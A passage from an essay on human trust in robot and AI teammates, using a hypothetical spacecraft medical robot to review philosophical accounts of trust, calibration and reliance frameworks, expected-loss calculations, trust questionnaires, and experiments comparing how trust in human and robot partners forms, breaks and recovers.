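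Another reply is that the trust is in the people behind the machine. According to Nguyen, Sanford Goldberg holds that people who are angry with a failed device are really holding its designers to account. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes (2010) are closer to the sceptics, though they are often read alongside this reply. They conclude that a notion of trustworthiness based on motives doesn't apply straightforwardly to intelligent systems, or to large systems that combine people with technology. But the individuals who design and run those systems do have motives, so a crew can trust those individuals in the ordinary sense.

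This is a sensible account of why astronauts trust a hatch, but it works less well for a robot that learns because, as Nguyen notes, the people who build machine-learning systems may not understand how they work. The medical officer could trust the makers to have trained the robot carefully and to be honest about its failure rate. That trust would extend to a grip the robot developed in month five only if the makers had grounds to vouch for how it learns as well as for the version they launched.

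Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Can we trust robots?* (2012), argues that people already live in social relations that involve trust, and he doubts that trust begins with a judgement. A robot that talks and works with people can enter those relations as something between a tool and a person. This seems a plausible account of how a crew would come to trust a robot, but it doesn't show that the trust would be well placed, since a friendly voice could lead them to trust an unreliable one.

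Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò (2020) propose a model of trust with layers. The lowest is simple trust, which is relying on something without checking up on it. Reflective trust adds reasons for thinking it trustworthy, and the full trust found between people adds still more. The medical officer could have simple trust in the robot, and reflective trust if its record justified it, but reserve full trust for her human colleagues. This is probably the most useful of the replies for a crew, because it replaces a yes-or-no question with the question of which layer a given task needs. Sending a robot for a bag may need only reflective trust, while confiding a fear of dying on the mission probably needs more.

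### Trust and checking

Ferrario and colleagues describe simple trust as excluding checking, and many philosophers say the same of trust in general. Baltes and colleagues call this view "anti-monitoring". They reason that if the medical officer watches the engineer throughout a repair, the engineer can disappoint her but has no opportunity to betray her. Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, define trust without regard to whether monitoring is possible.

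A first officer may check the captain's altimeter setting on every approach and still trust him with her life. Taken strictly, anti-monitoring implies that good flight crews don't trust each other, which is hard to believe.

The puzzle largely disappears once we specify what she trusts him to do. She knows he may misread a dial, but she trusts him to try, to admit when he is unsure and to listen when she corrects him. The altimeter check doesn't test any of these. If she secretly recorded him to find out whether he was reporting faults honestly, she would be monitoring what their trust depends on, and he would have reason to resent it. So monitoring can replace trust in one matter and leave it intact in another.

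Nguyen draws a related distinction between doubting something in general and questioning it in a particular case. A memory researcher can have general doubts about human memory, her own included, and still act without question on her memory of when she is seeing the doctor. Crews often do the reverse, questioning every valve setting without having any general doubts about the engineer who made it. On Nguyen's account, they arguably don't trust the engineer alone to set the valve, but they do trust a procedure that includes him and the person who checks his work.

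A crew can monitor a robot more thoroughly than it could decently monitor a colleague. Comparing the robot's reports with the camera footage won't offend it or spoil a friendship. But monitoring takes attention, which the medical officer can't spare when her patient is in pain, so there is reason to do the checking at another time or give it to someone else. Software could compare the robot's reports with its movements, and engineers on Earth could review the logs each week.

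Explanations raise the same problem. Baltes and colleagues report Ferrario and Loi's argument that explaining an AI system's output is itself a form of monitoring, so it can contribute to trust only indirectly, by making people's dealings with the system more trustworthy. If a robot justified every turn on the way to the locker, the medical officer would be expected to supervise it. The same explanations might be very useful during training, when she is deciding what she can safely stop checking.

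### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust is sometimes the right response to an AI system, even one that works. Research on trustworthy AI usually treats distrust as a problem to remove. They describe "healthy distrust" as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting.

Their example is a system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. If an insurer uses it to set premiums, a customer has reason to distrust it no matter how many certifications it has, because the insurer gains when the estimates are too high. A crew could face a similar problem. If the robot that fetches the scanner also sends medical data to the people who choose crews for later missions, an astronaut might reasonably be wary of it even though it handles equipment reliably.

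Paaßen and colleagues also think that trust and distrust can coexist, and that it is a mistake to treat them as opposite ends of a single scale. A person can trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. For example, the medical officer might trust the robot to bring the scanner but actively distrust its remarks about whether the patient looks worse. So far, healthy distrust is close to calibrated trust, which means matching trust to the system's ability at each task.

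Beyond calibration, they argue that people who oversee an AI system have to expect that it may fail, or they won't step in when it does, so oversight may require some distrust. This conflicts with Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. The medical officer gets the most from the robot once she stops questioning it, but that makes it harder for her to notice when it starts to go wrong. A crew of four might divide the two attitudes, with one person using the robot freely while another reviews its record with suspicion.

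Some psychological evidence suggests that suspicion can help. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Yaacov Schul and colleagues in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual environments, where routine strategies are less useful. A spacecraft emergency is such an environment. But psychologists have mostly studied distrust as a defence against dishonest people, and Paaßen and colleagues doubt that this defence plays much of a role with AI. Distrust can also lead people to reject correct information.

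Distrust also needs grounds. Someone who doubts an AI diagnosis needs experience with that kind of diagnosis, or with how such systems fail, and has to trust that experience. On the way to Mars, the medical officer may be the only person on board who has it. Even with that experience, a person's distrust is of little use unless they are allowed to act on it.

Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which people take when they decide to use a technology, and danger, which they face when they are merely exposed to it. For Luhmann, only risk involves trust. An astronaut who can decline the robot's help takes a risk when she accepts it. If the agency installs the robot and she has to work with it, she may be confident or resigned, but asking her to trust it makes little sense.

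The main objection to healthy distrust is that people will underuse systems that could help them. Paaßen and colleagues reply that delaying adoption is often worth it, given how many AI systems have been used for discrimination or surveillance. That is reasonable for an insurer's software, where waiting a year does little harm. But a crew can't stop to deliberate while the cabin is losing pressure, so it needs to raise its doubts and act on them well before launch.

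### What depends on the answer

Much of the dispute is about words. If Hatherley and Nguyen both watched the medical officer send the robot for the scanner, they could agree that she depends on it and has stopped thinking about it, and that it doesn't care about her or her patient. Hatherley would call her attitude reliance and Nguyen would call it a form of trust, but they would have no reason to ask for different tests before launch.

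Loose use of these words causes problems. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of a system and for people's perception of it. In the second sense, a space agency could make its robot more trustworthy by giving it a more reassuring voice, even if the robot worked no better. Baltes and colleagues found that some articles on coding assistants, co-written by employees of companies that want more people to adopt such tools, measured trust by how often programmers accepted the generated code. Yet many programmers use these assistants while distrusting their accuracy. A space agency would make the same mistake if it measured a crew's trust in a robot by how many errands they gave it.

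Calling a robot "trusted", like calling it a "medical assistant", may lead a crew to expect abilities that no one designed or tested. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who make and use it.

The qualities that sceptics say machines lack matter most in situations nobody foresaw. Heather Roff and David Danks make this case for autonomous weapons in *Trust but Verify* (2018). They distinguish trust based on a system's predictability from trust based on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. Predictability is enough for most equipment. But a weapon that adapts to a changing battlefield won't be as predictable as a rifle, so soldiers would need the deeper kind of trust, and Roff and Danks argue that current procurement and training give them no way to develop it. The paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but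 the argument also applies to a robot that adapts to a spacecraft.

Suppose smoke starts to fill the corridor while the flight engineer is fetching the scanner. The medical officer has never seen him in that situation, but she can be fairly sure that he will drop the errand and raise the alarm, because she knows what he cares about. A count of the robot's successful trips to the locker wouldn't let her predict what it would do in the same situation. A stable priority for the crew's safety over its current task might be enough to make the robot predictable, even without goodwill. But she would have to know that it had this priority and had kept it through seven months of learning.

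## Matching trust to what the robot can do

A robot that is dependable at the locker can be unpredictable in smoke, so the medical officer needs to judge it separately for each job and revise each judgement when the robot or the conditions change.

Much of the research on this problem builds on Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude that people can have towards machines as well as each other, and ask what information people need for their trust to match what a machine can do.

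### Performance, process and purpose

Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably. For the robot, that means its record of bringing the right bag. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

Lee and See match these three bases of trust to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other. The match is good for ability but looser for integrity and benevolence. The crew can learn a machine's purpose from a manual, which is not much like finding out whether a colleague cares about them. If the robot was trained by machine learning, what the designers intended may also differ from what the training produced.

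People also infer one basis of trust from another. After the robot completes 20 errands correctly, the medical officer may conclude that it reads the labels on the bags, when it has learned where on the shelf the scanner usually sits. She has good evidence of the robot's performance but is wrong about its process, so she won't expect it to fail when someone tidies the locker and moves the scanner. She could have predicted this failure if the engineers had told her how the robot picks out a bag.

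Lee and See cite studies of people which found that trust tends to be volatile when it has only one basis. This is a problem if a crew trusts a robot only because of its record. When the robot fails in a new way, the crew has nothing else to help them decide whether the failure was a fluke.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, the match between trust and ability, can fail in two directions. Trust above the machine's ability is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust. (Lee and See call the second "distrust", but a person can actively distrust a machine for reasons that have nothing to do with its ability.)

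Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in ability. Suppose the robot succeeds with 95% of rigid cases, 85% of soft bags and 50% of loose probes, and the medical officer expects 80%, 77% and 73%. Her expectations are right on average, since both sets of figures average just under 77%. But she expects too little of the robot with rigid cases and far too much with loose probes, where her overtrust could lead to someone being hurt. Her trust has poor resolution because it varies little between tasks, while the robot's ability varies widely.

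Trust can also differ in specificity. Trust with high functional specificity attaches to a particular function or mode, such as finding bags, rather than to the whole machine. Trust with high temporal specificity follows the machine's ability from moment to moment, so a crew member expects less of the robot when the lights fail or its camera fogs up. With low temporal specificity, her trust follows only long-term changes. Matching trust to ability is harder when the robot learns, because its ability can change even when nothing around it has.

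A crew can also adjust its trust too much in response to recent events. If a robot fails 15% of the time and its failures are independent, two errands in a row will both fail about 2% of the time. Over 200 errands the crew would probably see this a few times, and they would be wrong to conclude from each pair of failures that the robot had got worse.

The most suspicious member of a crew is not necessarily the best judge of a machine. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust. A crew that appoints one person to review the robot's record should probably choose someone who changes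 their opinion in response to evidence, whether or not they trust the robot at first.

### Misuse and disuse

Poorly matched trust matters because it can lead people to misuse or disuse automation, terms Lee and See take from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately by inadvertently violating assumptions on which its safe use depends. Disuse is rejecting capabilities that the automation has.

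The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a case of misuse. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills instead rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

Both terms describe reliance, so they don't always coincide with overtrust and undertrust. If the medical officer sends the robot for a loose probe only because she can't leave her patient, whether that is misuse depends on her alternatives. It doesn't depend on the outcome, because the robot will sometimes bring the wrong bag even when sending it was sensible.

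### When to rely, when to check and when to do it oneself

Calculating the expected loss makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the robot's success rate at the job and *q* the medical officer's own. An error that nobody catches causes a loss of *L*, and doing the job herself takes *c* in time and attention. A check takes *m* and catches a share *d* of the robot's errors. For now, a caught error adds no further loss. *L*, *c* and *m* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of delay to the patient's treatment.

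This example uses *p* = 0.85, *q* = 0.95, *c* = 4, *d* = 0.9 and *m* = 3. The value of *p* reflects the laboratory result for moving a medical bag, and the others are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Choice | Expected cost | If *L* = 20 | If *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the robot unwatched | (1 − *p*)*L* | 3 | 15 |
| Do the job oneself | (1 − *q*)*L* + *c* | 5 | 9 |
| Rely on the robot and check | (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *m* | 3.3 | 4.5 |

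When an uncaught error carries a penalty of 100, perhaps because the patient is getting worse, she should send the robot and check what it brings. When the penalty is 20, she should send it without checking. She should use the robot in both cases, even though it fails three times as often as she would. So a robot can be worth relying on before it matches a trained human, as long as its errors do little harm or somebody can catch them.

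The first answer depends much less on the robot's success rate than the second. At *L* = 100, sending the robot with a check has the lowest cost for any success rate between 40% and about 96%, so she hardly needs to know the rate. At *L* = 20, a fall from 85% to 80% changes the answer, because relying on the robot unwatched would then cost 4, while relying on it with a check would cost 3.4.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how many errors it catches. If a hurried glance caught only half of the robot's errors but still cost 3, relying with a check at *L* = 100 would cost 10.5, and she would do better to go to the locker herself. A clearer label on the scanner case, which makes mistakes easier to spot, could therefore help a crew as much as a better robot.

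The rule ignores the work of redoing an errand after a caught error. If she redoes it herself, with her usual chance of a mistake, the average loss from relying with a check at *L* = 100 rises from 4.5 to about 5.7, which is still the lowest of the three. The rule also uses a single *L* for very different failures, such as a robot honestly reporting that the bag is missing and a robot getting stuck out of sight. Finally, an average is a reasonable guide over hundreds of errands but a poor one when a single error could kill a patient, because a crew may accept a higher average loss to avoid that error.

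The figures also affect one another over time. As the medical officer gets used to good results, she may look less carefully, so that *d* falls without anyone noticing. She and the robot may also both misread the same torn label. But she learns something about *p* from each check, and doing errands herself keeps *q* high, so both are worth slightly more than the table shows. If the robot keeps learning, *p* can change too, and last month's answer may no longer hold.

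*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory task with a similar trade-off. Participants searched an aerial image for a target and chose one of two sources for an arrow pointing to it. The automated assistant answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. If only time mattered, and participants simply waited, the commander would be the better choice whenever a wrong arrow delayed them by more than about 17 seconds on average (five divided by 0.3). With shorter delays, the assistant would be the better choice despite its errors.

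### Asking people how much they trust

Researchers can find out whether a crew's trust matches the robot's ability by asking the crew or watching what they do. Asking is easier. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from one to seven.

The scale responds to differences between systems. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, each with 270 people, who read short descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a phone-plan adviser. Some of the systems described performed well or acted with integrity, and others did not. Trust scores were much higher for the better systems in every case. Statistical models that included these scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated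 intentions to use a system. But the participants only read about the systems and predicted what they would do, without having to act.

The same scale did much worse with pilots doing simulated tasks. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four tasks at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. Each aviator flew four trials of about five minutes, with automation that was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. They could switch it on whenever they liked, or when a prompt suggested it. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust scores after each trial predicted how long they used the automation.

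The type of task and the workload did predict use. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than other tasks, and followed prompts more often when their workload was high. They used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. This may have been reasonable, even though it looks like poor calibration, because more use was associated with better task scores, and help that is right 70% of the time can be worth having when there are four jobs to do. With only 17 participants, the study could also have missed a modest link between trust and use.

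In a larger experiment with similar results, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026, *Questioning trust in AI research*) asked 149 people to judge patterns in geometric figures with help from an AI system. Trust scores were only weakly related to how much people depended on the system. Their dependence matched the reliability the researchers had told them to expect. If the same holds on a spacecraft, giving a crew honest success rates for each task may help more than trying to make them feel confident.

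Lee and See's account allows for this gap. In their chain from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, trust comes well before reliance, and many things can intervene. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. The studies by McGrath and by Ranes are therefore compatible, since one measured intentions and the other measured behaviour under load.

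The questionnaires may also not all measure the same thing. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found 30 separate scales, along with many single questions that researchers had made up themselves. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, criticise the proliferation of concepts and the very uneven validation. Jian and colleagues meant the standard scale to run from distrust to trust along one line, but McGrath and colleagues found two factors in the answers, as earlier researchers had. A crew member who feels lukewarm about the robot could therefore get the same total score as one who trusts its grip but is suspicious of its reports.

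*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also criticises existing trust scales for focusing on whether a system works and neglecting the relationship people form with it. A crew that lives with a robot for months will probably form such a relationship. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study of people working with a talking robot, adds that questionnaires may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust. If so, researchers could learn little from an end-of-day score about temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in the robot's capability over time.

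A more basic problem with using such scores to measure calibration is that trust and ability are measured on different scales, so a trust score of 5.6 out of seven can't be compared with a success rate of 85%. Researchers can see whether the score changes when the robot's ability changes, but not whether the level of trust matches that ability. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly argues that a high or low trust score can't show that someone using an AI tool has good judgement, which depends on whether their trust changes with the evidence and whether their actions fit the risk.

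*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) gives an extreme example of how far trust could diverge from what a robot can do. The simulated team with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust of any scenario, 73.2, though it succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. No people took part, so the result comes from the rules Kalluri gave the simulated workers and isn't evidence about astronauts. It does show why a rising trust score isn't reassuring by itself.

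### Telling good help from bad

Watching behaviour avoids some of these problems, but counting how often people accept a machine's help doesn't show whether they accept it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found no agreed method. The experiments usually call it over-reliance when someone accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when someone rejects correct advice. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the review provides little evidence about people with an astronaut's training.

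Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two faults. A person may follow the machine too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The distinction matters because the remedies differ.

They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine's recommendation when it differs from her own. Cases in which the two agree don't count, because nobody can tell from those whom she followed. They then compare her results with three standards:

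- The baseline is the better of two blind policies, always following the machine or always following oneself.
- The benchmark is what an ideal reasoner would score, seeing the case and both recommendations and choosing the better one each time.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal reasoner would score if held to the person's own reliance level.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the machine too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the machine in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining human and machine could add.

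Suppose the medical officer and the robot disagree 100 times about which case holds the scanner, and the robot is right 60 times and she is right the other 40. The baseline is 60 correct choices, from always following the robot. If a careful reasoner could always tell from the labels and the lighting who was right, the benchmark would be 100, with a reliance level of 60%. The medical officer follows the robot 70 times and makes 66 correct choices. The best possible score at her reliance level is 90, because she must follow the robot ten times when it is wrong. She therefore loses ten correct choices to over-reliance and 24 to poor discrimination, which are 25% and 60% of the 40 that could be gained over the baseline. Telling her to trust the robot less would address the over-reliance, which is the smaller loss.

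Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the advice made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the advice too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' main problem was closer to poor resolution than to overtrust.

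A second reanalysis looks at an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than people were that even an ideal reasoner gained little from adding human opinions. Participants almost always did worse than they would have by following the system blindly. Telling them its accuracy still helped them judge when to follow it, and helped more than highlighting the words behind its verdict. A crew could be in the same position with a robot that is very good at one narrow job, where second-guessing it would mostly add errors.

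The method's main estimate of the ideal score treats the outcome of a case that occurred only once as though it had been predictable. This makes people look worse than they are, although Guo and colleagues say that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The method also assumes that people form their own answer before they see the machine's. That suits a diagnosis, but when a robot fetches the scanner, the medical officer doesn't first choose a bag herself.

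### Counting what miscalibration costs

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose tracking trust with a single running figure, the total reward a team would have earned by making the best choice every time minus the reward it actually earned. They call this difference the trust calibration distance and interpret it as the reward lost because people trusted the wrong opinions.

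They also built software to reduce the distance, using a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that picks one of several options according to the circumstances and adjusts its later picks based on the reward. Theirs estimated the best choice from each case and the opinions of the human and the AI system. An opinion counted as one to trust if it matched that estimate.

One test used records of 21 endoscopists diagnosing lesions from colonoscopy videos, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. A correct diagnosis earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, over 8,619 decisions. The doctors with advice finished 2,640 points short of the maximum, so they were wrong about 15% of the time. The AI system alone would have finished 2,316 points short, so the doctors did slightly worse than if they had always followed its advice. The best version of the bandit cut the shortfall to about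 761 points, which means it was wrong roughly 4% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but Henrique and Santos measured it by running the bandit on past decisions, so no doctor saw its suggestions or had the chance to ignore them. Another version of the algorithm did worse on the same data than the doctors had done unaided. A different version did best on each of the three datasets, so someone would have to choose the right one before the algorithm was useful.

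The distance also reflects more than misplaced trust. If a doctor and the AI system agree on a wrong diagnosis, Henrique and Santos count the lost points as miscalibration, even if nothing in the video could have revealed the mistake. A team with sensible trust but hard cases would therefore look badly calibrated. The figure is more useful for comparing teams on the same cases than for judging one team alone.

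The bandit also needs prompt, accurate feedback. A crew learns within minutes whether the robot brought the right bag, but may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right. The bandit would also have far fewer cases to learn from than the endoscopists' records contain, so most of its learning would have to happen on the ground.

Training on the ground should probably record both how much crew members say they trust the robot and how they act with it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system for chatbots that logs the user's ratings and the machine's state at every step, so researchers can see how a rating changes after the machine acts. In a mock-up cabin, the medical officer could say before each errand how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed, which would put her forecasts on the same scale as the robot's success rate. The log could also record whether she checked the bag and whether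 it was the right one. Schrills and colleagues found that asking people about trust didn't change how much they depended on the system, so asking for forecasts may not distort the results. If the trainers then made the robot worse at one task without announcing it, they could see how many errands passed before her forecast for that task fell, and whether her forecasts for the other tasks stayed the same.

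## How trust in robot and human teammates forms, breaks and recovers

Trainers could find out how fast the medical officer loses trust in the robot by secretly making it worse at one errand, but not whether she would lose trust in the flight engineer as fast if he began failing at the same errand. To compare the two, researchers have to give people either a human or a robot partner, make both partners behave the same way, and then make them fail. Several groups have done this, mostly with strangers and in a single session.

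### First impressions

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, studied trust in a new teammate. They asked 127 people, about three-quarters of them students, to imagine being the marketing expert in a team organising a book tour. The team's data analyst then left for another project, and the participants read an online profile of the replacement. The profile called the replacement a "data analyst AI agent" for 59 participants and a "data analyst" for the other 68, but was otherwise identical.

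Participants rated the AI agent slightly less trustworthy overall than the human (3.75 against 4.02 out of five). They also had less affective trust in it, meaning trust based on care and emotional ties (3.58 against 4.02). Their cognitive trust, which is based on competence and reliability, was nearly the same for both (4.24 against 4.28).

Participants also chose how the team should divide its work and respond to a change of plan, and the two groups chose alike. This is limited evidence about trust, partly because no participant actually worked with the new analyst. Georganta and Ulfert also counted leaving the division of work to a supervisor as low trust and deciding it together as high trust, but someone might prefer a supervisor for reasons unrelated to the analyst. The average score was only 0.58 out of four, and it was almost unrelated to how much people said they trusted their colleague.

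People have a better reason to choose carefully when money is at stake. *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) describes a trust game in which an investor gets $10 and decides how much to hand to a partner. The experimenters triple that amount, and the partner decides how much to send back. Some investors had a human partner, and others had a robot programmed to copy what human partners had done in similar games. In a third version, the robot's winnings went to another person.

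People invested similar amounts in humans and robots. This was sensible if they understood how the robot worked, because it paid back at the same rates as humans. But they were trusting a robot that copied human behaviour, and a robot crewmate's behaviour rule would come from another source.

Schniter and colleagues found that participants' social emotions, such as gratitude, anger, pride and guilt, did vary with the kind of partner, while non-social emotions, such as contentment and frustration, did not. Losing money is frustrating whoever keeps it, but in their account anger is a response to someone who cares too little about one's welfare, and a robot that has no use for money is an odd target for it. The readiness to feel betrayed that Holton describes may therefore be weaker towards a robot, even when people stake just as much on it.

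*Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, which reports an online trust game, likewise found no significant difference in players' trust whether opponents were described as robots, as AI or not at all. The opponent's name had more effect. Players trusted "jdrx894" more than "Michael", which suggests that small details can easily sway how much people trust a stranger.

Warmth seems to matter as well. Another trust game, with about 400 people, varied how warm and how competent an AI or human partner appeared. The main finding is the paper's title, *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. This fits Georganta and Ulfert's result that the AI analyst fell short on emotional ties but not on competence.

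A robot with good credentials might therefore get much the same errands as an equally qualified human newcomer. The medical officer can send it for a scanner without feeling attached to it. She may be slower to tell it that she has mislaid a drug, and a crewmate is less useful if others don't tell it about their mistakes.

### The expectation that machines do not err

Many researchers expect trust in machines to be easily lost because people expect machines to work almost perfectly, a belief called the perfect automation schema. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, use this schema to predict that people will initially think a robot more capable than a human. They also predict that people will lose more trust in a robot than in a human after a mistake, because people expect humans to make mistakes.

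A calculation with invented figures shows how one error could damage trust so much. Suppose the medical officer thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot is sound and succeeds on 99% of errands, and a 10% chance that it is defective and succeeds on only half. She expects it to succeed about 94% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single failure lowers the chance that it is sound to about 15% and its expected success rate to about 57%. Suppose she also thinks the engineer is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 80%. One failure lowers his expected success rate from 85% to about 83%.

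Given those beliefs, it is reasonable for her trust in the robot to collapse and then recover quickly, since five successes in a row would bring her expectation back to about 91%. But she may be wrong to think of the robot as either sound or defective. That thinking suits a pump, because a pump with a cracked seal leaks every time. A robot that fails on 15% of errands for a variety of reasons is neither sound nor defective, and she can learn little about it from one failure.

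Some evidence supports both predictions. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021, for the US Air Force Research Laboratory) describes an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people guessed the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest when the advice got worse.

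According to the main rival theory, which Clifford Nass helped to develop, people treat computers as social actors and apply the habits they use with each other, often without noticing. If so, a robot's mistake should reduce trust about as much as a human's would.

Alarcon and colleagues tested the two theories with a game for real money. Each of their 44 participants had $50 and lent between $1 and $13 per round to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent money back. The runner was either a human in another room or a NAO, a small humanoid robot, on a desk nearby. In both cases the participants really watched recordings of the same behaviour. After two good rounds, the runner let them down in rounds three and four in one of three ways:

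- In the ability version, it ran into buildings and wandered off to places with no boxes.
- In the benevolence version, it collected mostly red boxes, which earned money only for the runner.
- In the integrity version, it performed as well as before but sent back less than it had promised.

The participant got the same amount back in all three versions, so only the apparent reason for the loss differed.

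Participants rated the human and the robot about equally on all three qualities, before and after the failures. They lent both similar amounts at first, but more to the robot after the failures, the opposite of what the schema predicts. Perhaps a robot can't seem treacherous in the way a person can. But the study had only about seven people for each combination of two kinds of partner and three kinds of failure, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered. They also suggest that a robot keeping money for itself may have confused people.

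The wider research programme, which Alarcon's report summarises, involved 204 people in person and 953 online and gave mixed results. In one in-person experiment, participants lost more trust in the robot than in the human after failures of ability and of benevolence, though they lent the two similar amounts. In an online version, they lost more trust in the human after a failure of ability. When the runner withheld money for no visible reason, whether the runner was a human or a robot made no difference in either setting.

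Alarcon suggests that people's expectations of machines affect their judgment only when they can see why something went wrong. That would explain why people judged the human and the robot alike when the runner kept back money, but not why the result for ability reversed in the online experiment. In that experiment, people prone to all-or-nothing thinking also lowered their opinion of the robot's benevolence more than others did after it let them down. The schema may therefore describe some people much better than others, and a crew of four might include both people it fits and people it doesn't.

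### A mistake in a building task

Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tracked trust in a partner from first meeting through a mistake to an apology. Forty people aged 18 to 27 each built three figures from toy blocks, following spoken instructions from a partner who sat facing away from them. Twenty had a human partner and twenty had Navel, a humanoid robot. In the second round the partner gave wrong instructions and then admitted the error. Before the third round the partner apologised, explained what had happened and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions.

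Guo took trouble to make the partners comparable. The human partner paused before answering, as the robot did, and answered questions only at set points in the script. A language model handled the robot's answers, while the experimenter controlled its admission and apology. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each round, with these average scores:

| What participants rated | Partner | After the first round | After the mistake | After the repair |
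|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend on the partner | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to depend on the partner | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |
| All three together | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| All three together | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |

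The combined score fell by 1.31 points after the human's mistake and by only 0.33 after the robot's. But competence scores fell by nearly the same amount, about two points for the human and 1.8 for the robot. Almost all of the gap in the combined score comes in equal parts from benevolence and willingness to depend.

The benevolence score for the robot rose by more than a point after it gave wrong instructions. One likely reason is that participants filled in the questionnaire after the robot had admitted the error, which may have seemed unexpectedly considerate for a robot. They may also just have got used to the robot. Every group in Guo's experiment had a partner that made a mistake, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

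Willingness to depend fell to about 4.35 for both partners. It fell less for the robot because the robot's score had started almost a point and a half lower. So the combined score hides a fairly ordinary reaction to the mistake itself. When people saw that their partner had got the instructions wrong, they marked down a human and a robot by similar amounts.

The results gave little support to either prediction of the perfect automation schema. Participants didn't think the robot was more competent than the human at the start, and they didn't lose more trust in the robot than in the human after a mistake.

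Guo concludes that trust in the robot returned to its starting level but trust in the human did not fully return. The conclusion about the human is doubtful. In Guo's model, trust in the human ended 0.18 points below its starting level, but the 95% interval runs from 0.55 below to 0.19 above, so it may have recovered completely. Trust in the robot ended 0.48 points above its starting level, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.85. Participants were still less willing to depend on the robot than on the human, though the gap had shrunk from 1.34 points to 0.75.

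### Apologies, explanations and choices

Trust repair is anything a partner says or does to restore trust after a failure. Guo's participants got an apology, an explanation, a promise and then a faultless round, so we can't tell which of these helped. The faultless round may have helped most. If a robot brings a medical officer the wrong bag and then the right one, the second delivery is better evidence that she can rely on it than any apology.

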